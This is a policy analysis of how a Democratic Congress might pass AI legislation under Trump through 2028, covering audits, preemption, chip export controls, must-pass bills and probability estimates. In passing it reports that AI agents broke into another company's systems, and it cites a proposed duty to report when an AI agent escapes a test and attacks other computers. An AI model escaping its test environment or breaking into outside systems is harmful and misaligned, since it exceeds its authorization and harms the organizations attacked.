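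An electricity bill has the most Republican support on paper. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417–3 in September, and Trump's own Ratepayer Protection Pledge rests on the same principle, that technology companies should pay for the power they need. Vetoing a bill that made his pledge binding would embarrass him. But the House bill only asked states to consider new rates. Van Hollen's Power for the People Act goes much further, and it would lose Republican votes because it favors data centers that limit pollution and create good jobs. BAAJA has also made another law less urgent. Republicans can say that Congress has already acted and should wait to see what rules FERC writes.

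A narrower bill that only moved data centers with their own power supply ahead in the queue would have a better chance of winning over four Republican senators than one with labor and pollution conditions. BAAJA does little about wholesale and capacity prices, which are much of the reason that data centers raise household electricity bills in PJM's region, and Republicans from Pennsylvania and Ohio hear about those increases from their voters. But those two states will have only one Republican senator each, so at least two votes would have to come from elsewhere.

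### Bills that Congress has to pass

Mills, the Raymond James analyst, told Reuters that Democrats could also put AI rules into one of the routine bills that Congress must pass every year. The defense authorization bill is the obvious candidate. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and senior members settle much of its thousands of pages in private negotiations. A senator who would vote against an AI bill on its own may accept the same rules in a bill that also raises soldiers' pay.

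The best precedent for passing an AI law over Trump's veto is the annual defense bill he vetoed in December 2020, partly because Congress had refused to use it to repeal Section 230, the liability shield for websites. Congress overrode him by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. The bill included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which organized federal support for AI research, but Trump had no particular objection to that part.

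Lawmakers have also tried to use the defense bill to pass export controls on AI chips. In October 2025 the Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its version of the bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer their most advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it, the White House was unenthusiastic, and negotiators dropped it from the final bill that December.

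A year later, lawmakers are trying again. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, published by The Washington Sun in December 2026, reported that Congress was weighing tighter controls in this year's defense bill. Members can attach a measure to a bill that the president needs, but the leaders who negotiate the final text usually want to know that he will sign it. The smuggling that Nvidia's chief executive admitted to the Senate on 3 December should make the controls harder to drop from this year's bill.

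From January, Democrats will chair the committees that write the defense bill. They could include Warner's requirement that companies give the National Security Agency early access to new models, or a duty to report when an AI agent escapes a test and attacks another organization's computers. Both are clearly connected to national security. Negotiators would probably remove provisions without a clear connection, such as a ban on superintelligence or a rule about household electricity rates. The next defense bill will not be ready until late 2027.

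Congress could use the annual spending bills to give CAISI enough money to hire the people it would need for testing, which requires no new regulation. It could also use them to forbid the administration to spend money on particular activities. Since 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from using its funds to interfere with state medical marijuana programs, and Trump signed several spending laws that included the ban. Democrats could write a similar clause to stop the department from suing states over their AI laws.

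Refusing to fund the government until Trump accepted an AI bill would be far riskier. In the fall of 2025 Senate Democrats blocked funding for 43 days to get health insurance subsidies extended, but the government reopened without the extension. Democrats will have more control over the text of spending bills in 2027, but voters care much less about AI audits than about the price of insurance. Democrats are more likely to succeed by adding small AI provisions to a spending bill that both sides want to pass.

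### Trading federal rules for preemption

The more ambitious approach is a bargain in which Democrats get binding rules for AI developers and Trump gets a law overriding state rules. Both the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan and the Senate draft of September had this structure. Newton expects the industry to push for preemption in the new Congress, according to Newsroom America. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the election could produce a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

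The difficulty is deciding how much state law to preempt. The July FRONTIER Act overrides only state rules on catastrophic risk, mainly three laws in California, New York and Illinois. Many Democrats could accept that, because the federal rules would be stronger than the ones they replaced. But it would not give the industry much. Companies that build frontier models can already comply with those three laws, which have similar requirements. Their lobbyists worry more about state laws on chatbots, discrimination and training data, and about whatever state legislatures pass next.

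Trump and the companies would greatly value a broad clause overriding all of those state laws, but Democrats would have to agree to cancel laws that their own governors signed. House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours because it included a three-year version of such a clause. Trahan has since moved away from that approach and now wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, which leaves the two sides almost nothing to trade.

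Congress could compromise by overriding state laws on how companies build and test models, permanently or for five years, while leaving states free to regulate how AI products affect their residents. Trump already accepted in his 2025 order that states should keep their child safety laws. Democrats would probably insist that no state law lapse until its federal replacement took effect. Otherwise, state laws could lapse while the Commerce Department went two years without licensing any auditors.

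The Democrats' bargaining position may improve with time. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a federal one, and most state legislatures begin their sessions in January. Trump has less time than the companies, since he can claim credit for a national standard only if he signs it by January 2029. But some Democrats will prefer no deal. If they expect to win the presidency in 2028, they can keep the state laws now and pass a stronger federal bill later. That argument is weaker for anyone who believes, as many industry leaders do, that very powerful systems could arrive within two years.

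### What the Republican negotiators want

Several Republicans have already worked with Democrats on AI, but they want different things.

| Republican | Main AI effort | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Jay Obernolte | FRONTIER Act, with Trahan | Outside audits under a single national standard |
| Rep. Celeste Maloy | SAFE AI Act, with Beyer and Jacobs | Federal testing that leaves Utah free to set its own rules |
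| Sen. Josh Hawley | Testing bill with Blumenthal; liability bills with Durbin and Murphy | Mandatory tests and a right to sue AI companies |
| Sen. Ted Cruz | Talks with Sen. Amy Klobuchar | Preemption and few new duties for companies |
| Sen. John Thune | Talks with Klobuchar | A light federal framework |

Thune leads the Senate Republicans, so his support would matter more than any of the others'. In 2023 he and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required developers of the riskiest AI systems to assess their own products and certify that they met federal standards. The Commerce Committee approved it in 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. Thune can therefore accept some federal rules for AI, but the ones in his bill were mild, and Democrats now want outsiders to assess the systems.

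Cruz is harder to satisfy. He blocked Warner's bill in September and has proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from existing federal rules. If he agreed to an audit bill, other Republicans would take his support as proof that the bill was safe for the industry, and Democrats would have reason to wonder whether it was too weak.

Hawley already supports stricter rules for AI companies, but he opposes protecting them from state laws. A bill that preempts enough state law to win Cruz's vote could lose Hawley's, and Maloy has a similar concern about Utah's laws. Democrats therefore have to choose between a few populists who would support tough rules and a larger group around Thune that would support only weaker rules and want preemption in return. Four populists would be enough to end a filibuster, but only Thune's group could bring enough votes to discourage a veto.

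Other Republicans have backed narrower bills. Moran worked with Lieu on a requirement for kill switches. Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which the Senate blocked in September, would also have required a way for humans to shut a system down. Mike Lawler of New York joined Democrat Josh Gottheimer on a bill to develop national standards for tracking AI agents and checking who built them. Bills like these could pass more easily than the audit bills because they regulate a specific feature and raise the question of state laws less directly.

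### The fall in technology shares

Technology companies lost $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after the election, Smith reports, and the "Magnificent Seven", a group that includes Nvidia, Apple, Meta and Alphabet, had a historic loss. Claims Journal attributes the worst day, Thursday 5 November, to investors' fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and their doubts that the enormous spending on data centers would pay off.

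Investors had probably been nervous about AI spending for some time, and the election gave them a reason to sell, though it is hard to separate the two causes. The result was clear by Wednesday morning, so if the election alone had worried investors, most of the fall in share prices should have come then. Schumer promised on Thursday to tackle data-center costs, but a plan to make rich companies pay for their own power lines could hardly have wiped out trillions of dollars. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts expected AI spending to stay robust in 2027, so they did not think Congress was about to stop the industry.

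Politicians respond to falling markets. In September 2008 the House rejected a bank rescue, share prices collapsed, and the House passed a revised version four days later. In April 2025 Trump suspended most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, after markets fell sharply. Millions of Americans hold technology shares in their retirement accounts, and a Democrat from a closely divided district will not want Republicans to blame losses in those accounts on an AI bill.

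The pressure from falling shares mostly works against a pause or moratorium, which would directly reduce what the companies can build or sell. Audits would cost companies worth trillions of dollars very little. A settled national standard might even reassure investors, who would no longer have to guess what Congress will do next. The fall in shares therefore makes party leaders more likely to choose audits over a halt, but not much less likely to pass something.

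### Legislation after a crisis

Mills's main reason for optimism about legislation is that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. The accounting scandals of 2002 show how quickly this can happen. After Enron's collapse, the Republican House passed a mild reform in April. The Democratic-controlled Senate Banking Committee approved a much stronger one on 18 June. A week later, the telephone company WorldCom admitted to accounting fraud of nearly $4 billion. The Senate passed the stronger bill 97–0 on 15 July, and President George W. Bush, who had favored a weaker one, signed a final version on 30 July.

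That took only five weeks because the bill already existed, so senators didn't have to write new rules for auditors in the middle of a scandal. This is a good reason for House Democrats to pass an audit bill early in 2027, even if the Senate ignores it. After a serious accident, members will use whatever text has already been through hearings and a vote, and a bad bill could also pass quickly.

The events of 2026 suggest that the accident would have to be severe. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, employees warned in September that their products could kill everyone, and Congress still passed nothing to restrict AI. The July break-in did almost no visible harm to the public, whereas WorldCom's collapse cost investors and workers billions of dollars.

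Trump can also respond to a crisis without Congress. He has tended to respond to pressure over AI with voluntary measures. When people complained about power bills, he asked companies for a pledge, and he had an accord about three weeks after the September warnings. After a worse incident, he could lengthen the 30-day reviews or tell companies to withdraw a model, and some Republicans would say that was enough. Their argument would be weaker if the accident involved one of the six companies that had signed the accord and hired an auditor.

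### The forecasts

According to Reuters, any AI legislation faces "steep odds" while Trump is president, but Mills thinks people underrate its chances. Newsroom America reports that Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer predicts that Congress will pass a frontier-model bill early in 2027 and that Trump might sign it.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Mills doesn't give a number, and a probability that is higher than people expect can still be low. Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a bill but says only that Trump *might* sign it, so he could be right even if the bill never became law.

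Hashim's timing looks too optimistic for the Senate. Committees will spend part of January and February organizing. Trahan has not published the text of her revised bill, and the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft. The House could vote by late spring, but the Senate would first have to settle the dispute over state laws, which has defeated every attempt since 2025. Hashim has better grounds for his view of Trump, who has already accepted outside auditors and government review as long as they are voluntary. Trump also wants a national standard, which he can't get any other way.

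In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues that the veto gives Congress an opening to pass light-touch rules. Cato would prefer such rules under any president, but Londono is right that the veto matters, because it will push Democrats toward what Trump can accept. That could still include strict rules. If Trump cares mainly about preempting state laws and getting credit, he may not object much to strict audits of half a dozen companies.

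The chance of an audit law depends partly on whether AI causes a disaster. For a rough estimate, suppose there is a 25% chance that AI causes one by the end of 2028 serious enough to dominate the news for weeks, and that an audit law would then have a 60% chance. Suppose that without a disaster its chance is 20%, mostly through a bargain over preemption. The overall chance is then 0.25 × 60% plus 0.75 × 20%, or 30%, and half of that comes from the disaster scenario. If the chance of a disaster were 50% instead, the overall chance would be 40%.

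### Which proposals are most likely to become law

The percentages below are judgments and cover the period until Trump leaves office in January 2029. They could easily be wrong by a third or more, and their order is more reliable than their exact values.

| Proposal | Rough chance of becoming law |
|---|---|
| Tighter export controls on AI chips | 60% |
| Incident reporting, or money for federal testing of models | 50% |
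| A further law on data-center electricity costs | 40% |
| Mandatory outside audits of frontier developers | 30% |
| A federal right to sue over harm from AI | 15% |
| Government approval of models before release | 10% |
| A national data-center moratorium | 1% |
| A pause on AI development or a ban on superintelligence | under 1% |

Chip export controls have the best chance of becoming law because many Republicans already want them and Congress can add them to the annual defense bill. Trump is the main obstacle, since he has been friendly to Nvidia and likes to make export decisions himself. Incident reporting and money for testing could also pass because they are small enough to add to a must-pass bill and wouldn't stop companies from doing anything they do now.

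Another electricity law has broad support in principle, and Schumer has made electricity a priority. It ranks below the first two because BAAJA has made it somewhat less urgent, and because the version most likely to pass may add so little to existing law that Democrats decide not to pursue it. Audits have a clearer purpose but depend on the bargain over state laws.

A new liability law is less likely than the administration's statements suggest. Bessent favors liability but thinks existing law is enough, which is an argument against a new statute. Most Republicans, though not Hawley, are also reluctant to create new grounds for lawsuits. A bill limited to AI agents that hack into other people's systems would be more likely to pass than a general right to sue, because the victims of such hacking would include businesses.

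The chances of a law requiring government approval before release are the hardest to judge. The administration already reviews models and could easily decide it wants the power to block a release. But a president who can get companies to cooperate informally has little need for a law that would also bind him. Republicans in Congress may become more interested in 2028, if they start to worry about a Democratic president inheriting an informal power with no rules.

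A data-center moratorium would anger the building-trades unions as well as Trump, and states and towns are already blocking the projects that people most dislike. The pause and the ban lack majority support even among Democrats. Only a catastrophe could change that within two years, and even then Congress would probably take up the audit and testing bills first, because more of its members support them.
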